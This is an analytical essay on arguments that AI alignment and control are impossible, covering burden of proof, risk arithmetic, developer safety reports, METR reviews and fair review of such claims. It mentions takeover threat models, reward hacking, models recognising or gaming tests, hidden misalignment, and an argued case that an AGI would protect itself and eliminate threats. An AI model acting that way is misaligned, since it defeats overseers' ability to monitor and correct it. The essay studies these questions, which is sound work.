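That is only about half a page of text, so a requirement that nobody can avoid may still be practical to meet. It becomes impractical if the list of objectives has a separate entry for every situation that might ever arise. The model's premise is that alignment requires agreement on such a list. But people's values are at least partly related, since someone who objects to one form of cruelty will probably object to others, so a shorter list may be enough. People also don't have to agree about everything to agree that an AI should not kill them.

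The same paper concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when there are many possible situations and a limited number of samples. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how people measure success. Samples tend to miss rare situations. If a failure occurs once in ten million cases, a million random tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If people then use the system ten billion times, they can expect about a thousand failures.

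This is a realistic concern for AI systems with hundreds of millions of users. But it applies to random testing, and people can check a system in other ways. They can prove that a program adds correctly without trying every pair of numbers, and they can deliberately look for dangerous situations. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering everything evenly.

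The table lists what each argument rules out. A guarantee for all systems means a single method that gives the right answer about every system.

| Argument | A guarantee for all systems | A guarantee for one system | Acceptable risk in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues: harm is undecidable | Ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Gumbau Mezquita: safety under self-modification is undecidable | Ruled out | Not ruled out if a fixed checker limits the changes | Not ruled out |
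| Yampolskiy: no kind of control is complete and safe | Ruled out if control means obeying every order | Ruled out if control means obeying every order | Not ruled out |
| *The Control Problem*: the control loop misses lethal effects | Ruled out for self-sufficient machinery, if the premises hold | Same | Same |
| *The Control Problem*: substrate-needs convergence | Ruled out for self-sufficient machinery, if the premises hold | Same | Same, over a long enough time |
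| Panigrahy and Sharan: accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning conflict | Ruled out if an accurate, trusted AI must give it | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Nayebi: agreement has an unavoidable cost | Cheap agreement on very many objectives ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Nayebi: limited samples miss rare failures | Ruled out by random testing alone | Ruled out by random testing alone | Depends on how common and how serious the failures are |

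## Who should carry the burden of proof about alignment

Nobody has proved that people can or can't keep advanced AI acceptably safe. Developers, funders and governments must decide how to act anyway, so much of the dispute is about which side has to persuade the other.

### Yampolskiy's demand for proof of solvability

Yampolskiy puts the burden on the people who work on control. He writes that their research assumes the problem is solvable, but that nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument that it is, in principle or in practice. He also calls it "a standard practice in computer science" to show that a problem is not in a class of unsolvable problems before investing in a solution.

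Students of algorithms learn to check whether a new problem is undecidable or NP-hard, usually by showing that a solution to it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. A programmer asked to build a tool that detects every infinite loop can save years of work by knowing Turing's theorem.

But computer scientists usually show that a problem is solvable by solving it, so they can hardly require anyone to show that it is solvable before starting work. There are rare exceptions. In 1988 Michael Fellows and Michael Langston used a theorem about networks to show that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for deciding whether a network can be arranged in space so that none of its loops forms a knot, although nobody knew what the algorithm was.

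Researchers have often pursued goals without assurance of success. They spent decades lowering the exponent for 3-SAT without knowing whether a subexponential algorithm existed. The seL4 team verified a kernel more than fifty years after Rice proved that no program can verify all programs. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for resolving P versus NP, although nobody has shown that a proof exists either way.

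In computer science, only problems with infinitely many cases can be undecidable. A single yes-or-no question is always decidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. Building one safe AI is not a problem with infinitely many cases either, so the theory of undecidability does not apply to it.

Yampolskiy focuses on the hardest version of the control problem, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution to that version would also cover the easier ones. However, a proof that the hardest version is impossible does not rule out solving the easier ones. He leaves most of those for later work, but notes that a tic-tac-toe program is already fully controllable. Someone deciding about a particular system needs to know whether it is more like the tic-tac-toe program or the superintelligence.

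### Ellen's comparison with perpetual motion

Ellen grants that safe AGI may turn out to be possible, as flight did, but suspects that it may be the perpetual motion machine of our time. Ellen asks how testing one alignment method after another differs from medieval inventors building one wheel after another. A commenter replied that a well-designed first AI could build a successor that would stay reliable more or less forever. Ellen answered that the burden of proof was on the commenter.

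The comparison with perpetual motion makes the evidence for impossibility look stronger than it is. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but Ellen's argument has no comparable law connecting the limits of sensors and models to human extinction. The record of failure is also much shorter, since inventors tried to build perpetual motion machines for centuries, whereas few people worked on alignment before the 2010s.

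But the comparison also understates the case for putting the burden on developers. An inventor whose wheel stops turning has lost time and money, and anyone can see that it has stopped. A developer who is wrong about a self-sufficient AI could kill everyone and, as Ellen points out, nobody can safely find out whether the developer is wrong by building the system and watching what happens.

### The critics' replies

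One of Ellen's critics objected that these considerations show at most that the problem is unsolvable in practice, and advised anyone who wanted a ban to argue instead that building such AI is unwise. Ellen replied that a problem unsolvable in practice would be reason enough to restrict AI companies. That is correct, but the restriction would be justified only while the practical difficulty lasted, whereas a logical impossibility would justify making it permanent.

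Critics also offer human beings as an existence proof. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who calls friendly AI theoretically impossible is making a claim about every possible mind, including human ones, and some humans are nice. Ellen's critic argued that an individual can acquire a restraint, since children learn to use a toilet. The critic added that a whole society can maintain one for many generations, since most Hindus in India do not eat cows. Ellen answered that people have reasons to spare cows, because they need nearly the same surroundings as cows and benefit from keeping them. Ellen argued that self-sufficient machines would have neither reason to spare people, and that almost every one of them would have to hold back.

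The examples refute the broadest claim, that no intelligent being can live alongside weaker ones without destroying them, but they do not show that anyone knows how to build an AI with such restraint. The human record is also mixed. Europeans first described Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee, in 1741, and hunters had wiped it out by about 1768.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that an impossibility claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. He asked people to study the problem in the best available technical detail before declaring it impossible, especially when so much depends on the answer. Yampolskiy agrees and presents his own paper as an attempt to do this. He also quotes Yudkowsky's later distinction between "impossible" meaning that somebody has a proof from stated axioms and "impossible" meaning "I can't see any way to do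 that." Yudkowsky said he had always used the word in the second sense.

One side asks for a proof that control is possible and the other for a proof that it is impossible, and neither is likely to get one soon. If both keep waiting, whichever side has the presumption wins by default, which was Walker's complaint about Whately's scheme. One way to avoid this is to set the burden of proof separately for each decision somebody has to make, rather than once for the whole debate.

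### Publishing and funding

A bad impossibility argument may mislead the public, but critics can answer it once it is published. An editor who rejects a sound one may suppress an important warning. The author should therefore have to define terms exactly, list the premises and give steps that others can check. The author should not have to prove that the premises are true of real AI systems, because readers can help investigate that after publication.

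Funding research into impossibility would also cost relatively little. Ellen noted that a large charitable funder had spent tens of millions of dollars on technical research that assumes a solution exists, and suggested spending a few million on the opposite hypothesis. If a programme costing $3 million had a 1 per cent chance of showing that $1 billion of planned research was hopeless, it would save $10 million on average. The programme might also be useful if alignment is possible. Designers of distributed databases learned from the theorem of Fischer and colleagues which premises they could change, and alignment researchers could learn the same from an exact theorem about AI. Applicants should need a credible plan for reaching a precise result, but should not have to show in advance that alignment is impossible.

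### Abandoning alignment research

Someone who wants a whole field to stop should have to meet a much higher standard of proof. Giving up alignment research would not stop companies from building AI, so if alignment is possible, the world could end up with dangerous systems but not the methods that would have made them safe.

Continuing hopeless research wastes money and talented people's time. Ellen's argument suggests that it may also help developers justify continuing development by promising a future solution. This is a serious point, and the harm from wrongly continuing the research could be much greater than the loss of its budget. But alignment research is useful even if no one can ever align a superintelligence, because researchers also look for signs that existing models are deceptive or dangerous, and anyone who wants to stop a developer needs that kind of evidence.

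An impossibility theorem would justify ending alignment research only if there were strong evidence for its modelling premise and it covered the systems people are working on. Ellen's arguments do not cover those systems as long as AI depends on human workers.

### Permitting a dangerous system

A regulator who wrongly refuses to permit a system delays whatever good it would have done, including any lives it would have saved. This harm can be large, but the regulator can reverse the decision later, which would be impossible if a wrongly permitted system caused human extinction. This is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on the developer.

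The developer has to prove only that the system in question is safe enough, and an opponent has only to raise a serious doubt that the developer cannot answer. Neither has to prove that alignment is possible or impossible in general, so the regulator can decide without anyone settling that question.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a warning should have to clear a lower bar when the possible disaster is bigger. One of its examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching in very cold weather, because cold could stiffen the rubber seals between the rockets' sections. Boisjoly later testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed, and that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe. They could not, so the launch went ahead, and the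 shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

One objection is that the principle could forbid almost anything, since anyone can invent a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that it matters who raises the concern, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Those probabilities are rough and disputed, but so were the engineers' estimates for *Challenger*, because nobody had run large statistical trials.

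Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a similar objection, that nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so the world seems just as likely to end if you keep holding the pencil. Regulators could therefore reasonably require, as a minimum, that a warning describe how the harm could happen, which Ellen's does and a mugger's usually doesn't.

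### A calculation with the argument's own reliability

Ord and colleagues start from the observation that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the risk from a flawed argument alone is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

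One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which used about 30 steps to estimate that the risk of producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 0.3 per cent.

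That analysis was flawed because it counted the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence that such collisions are safe, when people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed and corrected the error, and their estimate of the risk was even lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example from the Large Hadron Collider, where the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such a number is far larger than the number itself.

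Doubt about an argument raises very low probability estimates and lowers very high ones. An impossibility theorem gives a very high estimate, because its conclusion is certain if the argument is sound. Let X now be the claim that people cannot keep some kind of AI acceptably safe. The argument for X is sound only if the proof is correct and the modelling premise is true. Ord and colleagues similarly divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations, and treat the correctness of the calculations as independent of the rest. If the correctness of the proof is likewise independent of the truth of the premise, then P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, is the chance that the proof is correct multiplied by the chance that the premise is true.

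The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose the proof has a 90 per cent chance of being correct and the premise a 20 per cent chance of being true, so P(A) is 18 per cent. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as Ruffini's did, so let P(X|not A) be 10 per cent. Then

P(X) = 1 × 0.18 + 0.10 × 0.82 = 0.262

or about 26 per cent. The table shows how this changes if a machine checks the proof, or if researchers find good evidence for the premise.

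| | Proof correct | Premise true | Argument sound, P(A) | Safety impossible, P(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 20% | 18% | 26% |
| Machine checks the proof | 99.9% | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Good evidence for the premise | 90% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Both | 99.9% | 60% | 60% | 64% |

Checking the proof adds only about two percentage points here, while evidence for the premise adds more than thirty, because most of the doubt was about the premise. If the premise had been secure and the proof doubtful, checking the proof would have added more than evidence for the premise.

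A long list of impossibility arguments should get less weight if they share a doubtful premise. Suppose there are five arguments, each with a 20 per cent chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. But if all five depend on the same doubtful premise, such as that safety requires a perfect guarantee, and have no other weaknesses, they are either all sound or all unsound, and the chance remains 20 per cent. Yampolskiy draws on theorems from many fields, and several of them need a premise of this kind to apply to AI safety.

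### Different thresholds for different decisions

How high P(X) has to be to justify stopping alignment research depends on how bad it would be to be wrong either way. Suppose giving up research that would have succeeded is nine times as bad as continuing research that cannot succeed. Stopping then makes sense only if P(X) is above 90 per cent, and none of the cases in the table comes close. If Ellen is right that the research encourages dangerous development, the two mistakes might be equally bad. The threshold would then be 50 per cent, and the last two cases would pass it. People who agree about the mathematics can therefore still disagree about whether to stop.

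Much lower values of P(X) are enough to justify refusing permission. Suppose P(X) is only 5 per cent, but releasing the system would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster if X is true. The risk is then at least 2.5 per cent, which is 25 times the limit for a regulator who accepts no more than one in a thousand. Even if there were no other risks, the developer would have to bring P(X) down to 0.2 per cent or less to meet that limit. So a regulator could reasonably refuse permission because of an impossibility argument that nearly everyone thinks is wrong, while a funder could reasonably continue to support alignment research.

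Getting below such a limit with a single safety argument is difficult, since the argument itself may be flawed. Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, as a 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider did. The study first argued that any black holes the collider made would decay almost at once. If they didn't, they should still keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have been trapped inside the Earth long ago. If that was wrong too, black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues approved of this approach but still thought the collider's safety case needed more work.

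### Where developers carry the burden now

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in force until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do this safely and controllably, and strong public support. This puts the whole burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. The standard is high, because persuading a regulator or a few independent experts would not be enough. If safe superintelligence is impossible, the consensus should never form, and the ban would continue without anyone having to prove the impossibility.

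OpenAI proposed a more gradual rule on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

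Under this rule, developers may continue until they reach a limit, so the limits have to be in the right places. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that this score leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could use that stage to make a model much more capable without getting any closer to the limit.

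Some developers already publish safety arguments for outsiders. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as practice for obligations that might apply later, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the case about misaligned models into eight claims. One is that hidden misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely. Another is that "threat modeling is sufficient". This is in effect a modelling premise, because if the company has overlooked a way for its models to do harm, the other claims may not cover it. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

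METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an earlier Anthropic report, METR had also agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR relied partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

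In both cases the reviewers accepted the developer's conclusion even though the developer had not met its burden of proof. They had good reason to, but evidence that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe is of little use in judging a stronger successor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again judged the risk from the models of mid-July to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating research.

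Anthropic also had some power over the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from its internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. But a patent applicant cannot veto an examiner's decision, and a regulator could not rely on a reviewer who needed the developer's permission to publish.

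Even an independent regulator would have trouble saying what evidence is enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is premature to talk of verifying safety claims, because companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. The Bureau of Standards had meters for testing Joseph Newman's machine, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Good results on an alignment test may mean only that training has taught the model to game the test.

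## How a community can give an impossibility argument a fair hearing

Before regulators or funders act on an argument that alignment is impossible, someone needs to check it. So far most of the checking has happened in the comment sections of LessWrong, where many alignment researchers post their work, and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, whose readers look for the most effective ways to do good.

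### Votes and comments

By January 2026 *The Control Problem* had 56 points and 46 comments on LessWrong, according to *Limits to Control*, the site's page on the subject. The same post had 4 points on the EA Forum. In a list of Remmelt Ellen's EA Forum posts, most of those on impossibility scored below 10, and one from January 2023 scored −19. Two of his posts on other subjects scored 87 and 79, so readers were not simply hostile to him. But an author can't tell from a score of 4 which step of the argument readers rejected.

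The best-known criticism is a comment on *Presumptive Listening*, a December 2022 post in which Ellen asked alignment researchers to be patient with Landry's unfamiliar writing. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied after what he called a light reading. He had followed a link to an article in which Landry claims it is "100% possible to know" that aligning AGI is "100% impossible". Landry compares the proof to Galois theory, the branch of algebra that explains which equations can be solved with roots. Christiano wrote that he was "very much in the market" for that type of argument, but he found no mathematics in the article and no link to a fuller version. He concluded that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery".

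Another commenter thought Christiano was demanding more rigour than people usually do. But Christiano was entitled to stop reading, and he said how little he had read and why he stopped. He also allowed that the scientific community might have a blind spot, and suggested a clearer explanation as the next step. A word like "crankery" is still a problem, because other people can repeat it without the reasons.

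Christiano's most useful remark was a specific objection to Landry's claim that nobody can fully analyse the long-term effects of an AI. He pointed out that the same is true of having a child. The objection applies Aaronson's test of whether an argument would also prove something false. When a critic of *The Control Problem* asked a similar question, Ellen answered that machines, unlike children, need different surroundings from other people. If that is the important difference, the argument depends on what machines physically need, which researchers can investigate without the halting theorem.

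Ellen admits that some of Landry's answers first struck him as a "word salad". He came to accept the argument over many months and then tried to write seven summaries, but each needed a lot of one-to-one explanation. This makes the argument hard to review, because a reader who needs the author's help cannot easily tell whether they were persuaded by the argument or by the author.

### Attempts to restate the argument

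In March 2024, Will Petillo set out the argument in nine parts in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, without saying whether he believed it. Several readers agreed that the crux was premise 5, that preserving an AI's goals against evolutionary pressure would take more control than any system can have. Petillo had written that proving this premise was beyond the scope of the post, and a reader asked for a link to the proof.

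Ellen replied but did not provide the formal reasoning, because he saw no point in moving on to it until people understood the overall shape of the argument. In his experience, people usually didn't reach that understanding unless they spent at least a fifth as much time on the argument as he spent explaining it to them. Wanting readers to understand the argument first is reasonable, but he could have published the formal version as well. Readers who weren't ready for it could have ignored it, and a stranger might have found a mistake or confirmed a step.

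Ellen kept trying to explain the argument more clearly. After he added explanatory boxes to *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, a July 2025 post, a reader reread it but was still unsure what physical material such an AI would run on, and so how widely the argument applied. Ellen also wrote shorter posts, including *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, which answers the objection in its title.

He also helped to organise the *Limits to Control Workshop*, hosted by HΩ and planned for three days in June 2025 at the University of Louisville. The speakers included Landry and Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*. In his talk on theoretical limits to control, Sandberg asked, "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The workshop's reading list included a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg and two colleagues.

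The organisers invited researchers who were working on these limits or deeply interested in them. Such a group is better suited to improving an argument than to judging it. When a commenter asked whether the workshop would consider AI that wants people to control it, an organiser said this was not on the agenda but invited the commenter to run a session on it.

### Other impossibility arguments

Journals publish impossibility arguments about AI. Yampolskiy's article on the impossibility of predicting everything a smarter agent will do appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, according to a citation in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), an earlier version of his controllability paper. Alfonseca and colleagues published an impossibility argument in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and Melo and colleagues answered the same kind of argument in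 another journal. The papers included definitions that opponents could examine.

Yampolskiy's paper also reached non-specialists. In *Is AI Alignment Impossible?*, a LessWrong reader who had skimmed the paper and found it frightening asked what others thought. One commenter replied that even if every version of control Yampolskiy describes is impossible, people might still be able to build AI that makes the future much better. The commenter accepted the theorem but questioned whether people need the kinds of control it rules out.

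A short argument can get a good answer from a single reader. *AGI is impossible to control*, posted on Futurium, a discussion site run by the European Commission, argued that an AGI would know there might be threats it was unaware of, and would therefore have to find and eliminate threats, whatever goal people had given it. The post added that ChatGPT agreed. Kristijonas Cyras replied in January 2024 with a few sentences and suggestions for further reading. He wrote that the post was probably wrong about what alignment researchers assume, since they do expect AGI to come up with goals of its own. He also wrote that the last step of the argument did not follow, though it resembled a well-known idea, that an AI has reason to protect itself because it cannot achieve its goal if it is destroyed.

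*AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible* claims that an outcome of infinite value might exist, so an AI would pursue it at the expense of everything else. Its author asked for help in finding a mistake. The first person to reply said there were several but declined to list them, though others explained their objections. One wrote that "outcome with infinite utility" had no defined meaning, so nobody could assign it a probability. Another pointed out that infinities break the usual calculation of expected value. With a 99 per cent chance of infinite good and a 0.001 per cent chance of infinite harm, the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The author responded by asking the critics to prove that no such outcome exists. The critics were right to refuse, because it was the author's job to define the term.

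### The cold fusion reviews

Scientists have reviewed other disputed claims more systematically. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water at room temperature. The US Department of Energy had a panel of 22 people assess the claim and recommend what research should follow. The panel included electrochemists and materials scientists as well as nuclear physicists, and some members visited laboratories trying the experiment. In November the panel reported that the evidence for a new nuclear process was not persuasive. It advised against a special research programme but was sympathetic to modest funding for well-designed experiments.

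Steven Koonin, a physicist on the panel, had told a conference in May that the experiments were wrong and blamed incompetence and perhaps delusion. He had his reasons, but supporters of cold fusion could fairly doubt that he would change his mind. Norman Ramsey, one of the two chairmen, reportedly insisted on a more open-minded preamble. In it, the panel conceded that people can dismiss any failure to find cold fusion by saying the experiment did not work for some unknown reason. Defenders of an impossibility argument can protect it in much the same way, by saying that every critic has misunderstood it.

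The department held a second review in 2004, after a group of cold fusion researchers asked for one and submitted a summary of their best evidence. Nine reviewers assessed the summary by mail, and nine others attended a day of presentations. The department asked them to evaluate the evidence, judge whether it was conclusive, and say whether more research was justified. They split about evenly on whether the experiments had produced excess heat. Two-thirds of those who commented did not find the evidence for nuclear reactions conclusive, one was convinced, and the rest were somewhat convinced. Nearly all thought that agencies should consider individual proposals for good experiments, and nobody recommended a dedicated federal programme.

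People who disagreed about whether cold fusion experiments produced excess heat could still agree on what to fund. A single vote on whether cold fusion was real would have hidden that agreement. Reviewers of an argument that AI alignment is impossible could likewise vote separately on whether the proof is valid, whether its premises fit real AI systems, and whether anyone should fund further work on it.

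Neither panel did experiments. Google later spent around $10 million on experiments by about 30 researchers at several institutions. They reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no sign of cold fusion. They did not claim to have settled the question, because they had found it very hard to pack as much hydrogen into palladium as supporters consider necessary. The work had other benefits, including better instruments for measuring heat. The team began as outsiders to the dispute and tried to make the effect work, which made its negative result more convincing than another statement that cold fusion contradicts nuclear physics.

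### Steorn's jury

In August 2006 the Irish company Steorn placed an advertisement in *The Economist* claiming to have a technology that produced free energy, and invited scientists to test it. Steorn selected a jury of 22 scientists and engineers from the applicants. In June 2009 the jury unanimously reported that the company's attempts to demonstrate the claim had not shown any production of energy, and it stopped work.

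The verdict was credible because it went against Steorn, which had chosen the jury. A favourable verdict would have been much less convincing. The jury's short public statement left out what Steorn had shown the jurors and why this took more than two years. A better agreement would have set the test, the deadline and the publication of the results in advance. The Bureau of Standards did part of this when it sent Joseph Newman its test plan.

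### Stating the claim and finding the disagreement

The most useful rule for alignment arguments, and one of the easiest to follow, is that the author should state on one page what goal is supposed to be impossible, what means the claim covers, and what premises the argument needs. The goal was unclear to a commenter on Ellen's post *Designing for perpetual control*, who asked whether "control" meant control by people or control of the AI systems by themselves, and thought only the first was clearly infeasible. A similar ambiguity prolonged the quarrel between Huygens and Gregory.

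This rule could exclude an author who has a good idea but cannot yet state it exactly. An editor could help the author with one draft, or suggest presenting the idea as a conjecture. Either would still take much less work than the hours of conversation Ellen asks for.

Critics should then name the first step they reject. Ellen asked for this under *The Control Problem*. He compared his critic to someone who erases part of a colleague's proof on a chalkboard, writes in different axioms, and then says the conclusion is too strong. The request was fair, but the author has to accept "I cannot tell what step 2 means" as an answer. A critic should also be free to refute the conclusion without finding the error, as Nicole did with Mathulon's value for pi.

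### Reviewers, reasons and appeals

Reviewers with no stake in alignment are hard to find. Many alignment researchers have built careers on the hope that the problem is solvable, and the people who know Landry's work best are mostly his collaborators. A panel could draw instead on neighbouring fields, such as control theory and evolutionary biology, and let each side object to a few proposed members. *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper by Boudry and Friederich in *Philosophical Studies*, has already examined a related claim by Dan Hendrycks, that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Outsiders may miss technical points about AI, so the panel would also need someone who builds it.

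A community that rejects an impossibility argument should give the author a written reason, even if it is only one sentence identifying the faulty step. The Paris Academy tried responses ranging from patient teaching to silence, and found that authors who got a reason often sent a new version, so one appeal is enough. A different reviewer should handle the appeal, and the author should have to show that the first reviewer misread the argument or overlooked something in it.

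The institution should also publish its reasons and say what would make it reconsider. For an alignment argument, this might be a proof of the step the reviewers rejected, or evidence about how real AI systems behave. The Department of Energy had good reason to review cold fusion a second time, since fifteen years of new experiments had accumulated. A public record also makes it easier to find an objection like Grete Hermann's when the reviewers are wrong.

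### Prizes and formal proofs

A prize could attract people who would otherwise have no reason to read the argument. The American banker Andrew Beal offered one for either a proof or a counterexample to a conjecture related to Fermat's last theorem. A prize for premise 5 should also pay equally for proof and refutation, because rewarding only refutation would suggest that the sponsor had already decided the premise was false. Wolfskehl's prize attracted a very large number of attempts, which a new sponsor could avoid by accepting only machine-checked proofs of a statement that both sides had agreed on in advance.

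Getting both sides to agree on that statement might be worth more than the prize. The reviewers would still have to judge whether the premises describe real machinery, but having them written out would make this much easier.

### A reviewer's questions about premise 5

Premise 5 compares the control an AI would need with the control it could have. The table lists the first questions a reviewer might ask about the premise and the replies that *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* and *The Control Problem* offer.

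| Question | Answer in the posts |
|---|---|
| What must the AI preserve? | Its original goals, in Petillo's version; conditions in which people can survive, in Ellen's |
| Which control systems does the claim cover? | Every possible kind |
| How does one measure an amount of control? | No unit or formula |
| Why is the necessary amount always larger? | Sensors and models are limited, and small errors can grow |

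Petillo illustrates the last answer with two physical systems. The molecules in a gas move chaotically, but their motions average out, so the pressure is predictable. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors in a forecast can grow until the forecast is useless. He suggests that a world containing a superintelligence may be more like the three-body system.

However, people can control unstable systems. The pulls of the Sun and the Earth make the James Webb Space Telescope's orbit unstable, so a small error would eventually carry it away. Engineers keep it in place by measuring its position and firing its thrusters every few weeks, before any error grows large. A reviewer would ask whether an AI could also correct its errors in time.

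A simple model makes this question exact. Suppose a harmful variant of some component multiplies by 1 + g each month, and inspectors then find and remove a share d of the copies. The number of copies changes each month by a factor of

(1 + g)(1 − d)

The variant dies out if inspectors remove more than g/(1 + g) of its copies each month, where g is the monthly growth rate without removals. If g is 10 per cent, they have to remove at least 9.1 per cent of the copies each month. If they remove 20 per cent, the number of copies falls by 12 per cent a month. If they remove 5 per cent, it grows by 4.5 per cent a month and is about 80 times as large after 100 months.

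In this model the necessary amount of control is 9.1 per cent, and nothing prevents a system from exceeding it. Premise 5 therefore does not follow from imperfect control and selection for growth alone. It needs a further premise about the real world.

Ellen replies, with good reason, that inspectors remove only the variants they can detect. For a variant they cannot detect, d is zero, so it keeps growing however well they deal with the others. He adds in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025) that evolution works through all the physical interactions between components and their environment, whereas a control program works only through digital processing. This makes it plausible that some variants would escape notice.

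But premise 5 requires more than that. Ellen and Landry would have to show that, in every possible design, some variant will spread unnoticed until it is too late to stop, and that its effects will be lethal to people. A reviewer could return the argument and ask only for this proof, which would answer the objection their readers consider most important. If they can show only that this outcome is likely for some designs, a regulator could still use the result as a warning about those designs.

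### The cost in expert time

Reviewing impossibility arguments in stages, and stopping early when one fails, leaves experts time for other work. Most of these arguments are wrong, and someone who spends a month on each will achieve little else. Suppose a panel receives 100 arguments a year and spends half an hour on each, checking only whether the author has stated the goal, means and premises. That takes 50 hours. If ten pass and two reviewers each spend four hours on every one, that adds 80 hours. If one of the ten deserves a full week from both reviewers, that adds another 80.

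The total is 210 hours a year, a little over five weeks of one person's work, which would cost $42,000 at $200 an hour. These numbers are invented, and a well-known panel might receive many more submissions. It could limit how often each author may submit, as the ACM journals do. Authors could also use an AI model to look for undefined terms before submitting, though the Futurium post illustrates why a chatbot's agreement shouldn't be treated as a review.

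A community that refuses to hold a review still spends some of this time. *The Control Problem* and *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* drew 46 comments each on LessWrong, many of them long, and later readers have to work through them without a verdict on premise 5. Two reviewers with a written question could have used some of that time to ask Ellen and Landry for the missing proof, and then published the answer.
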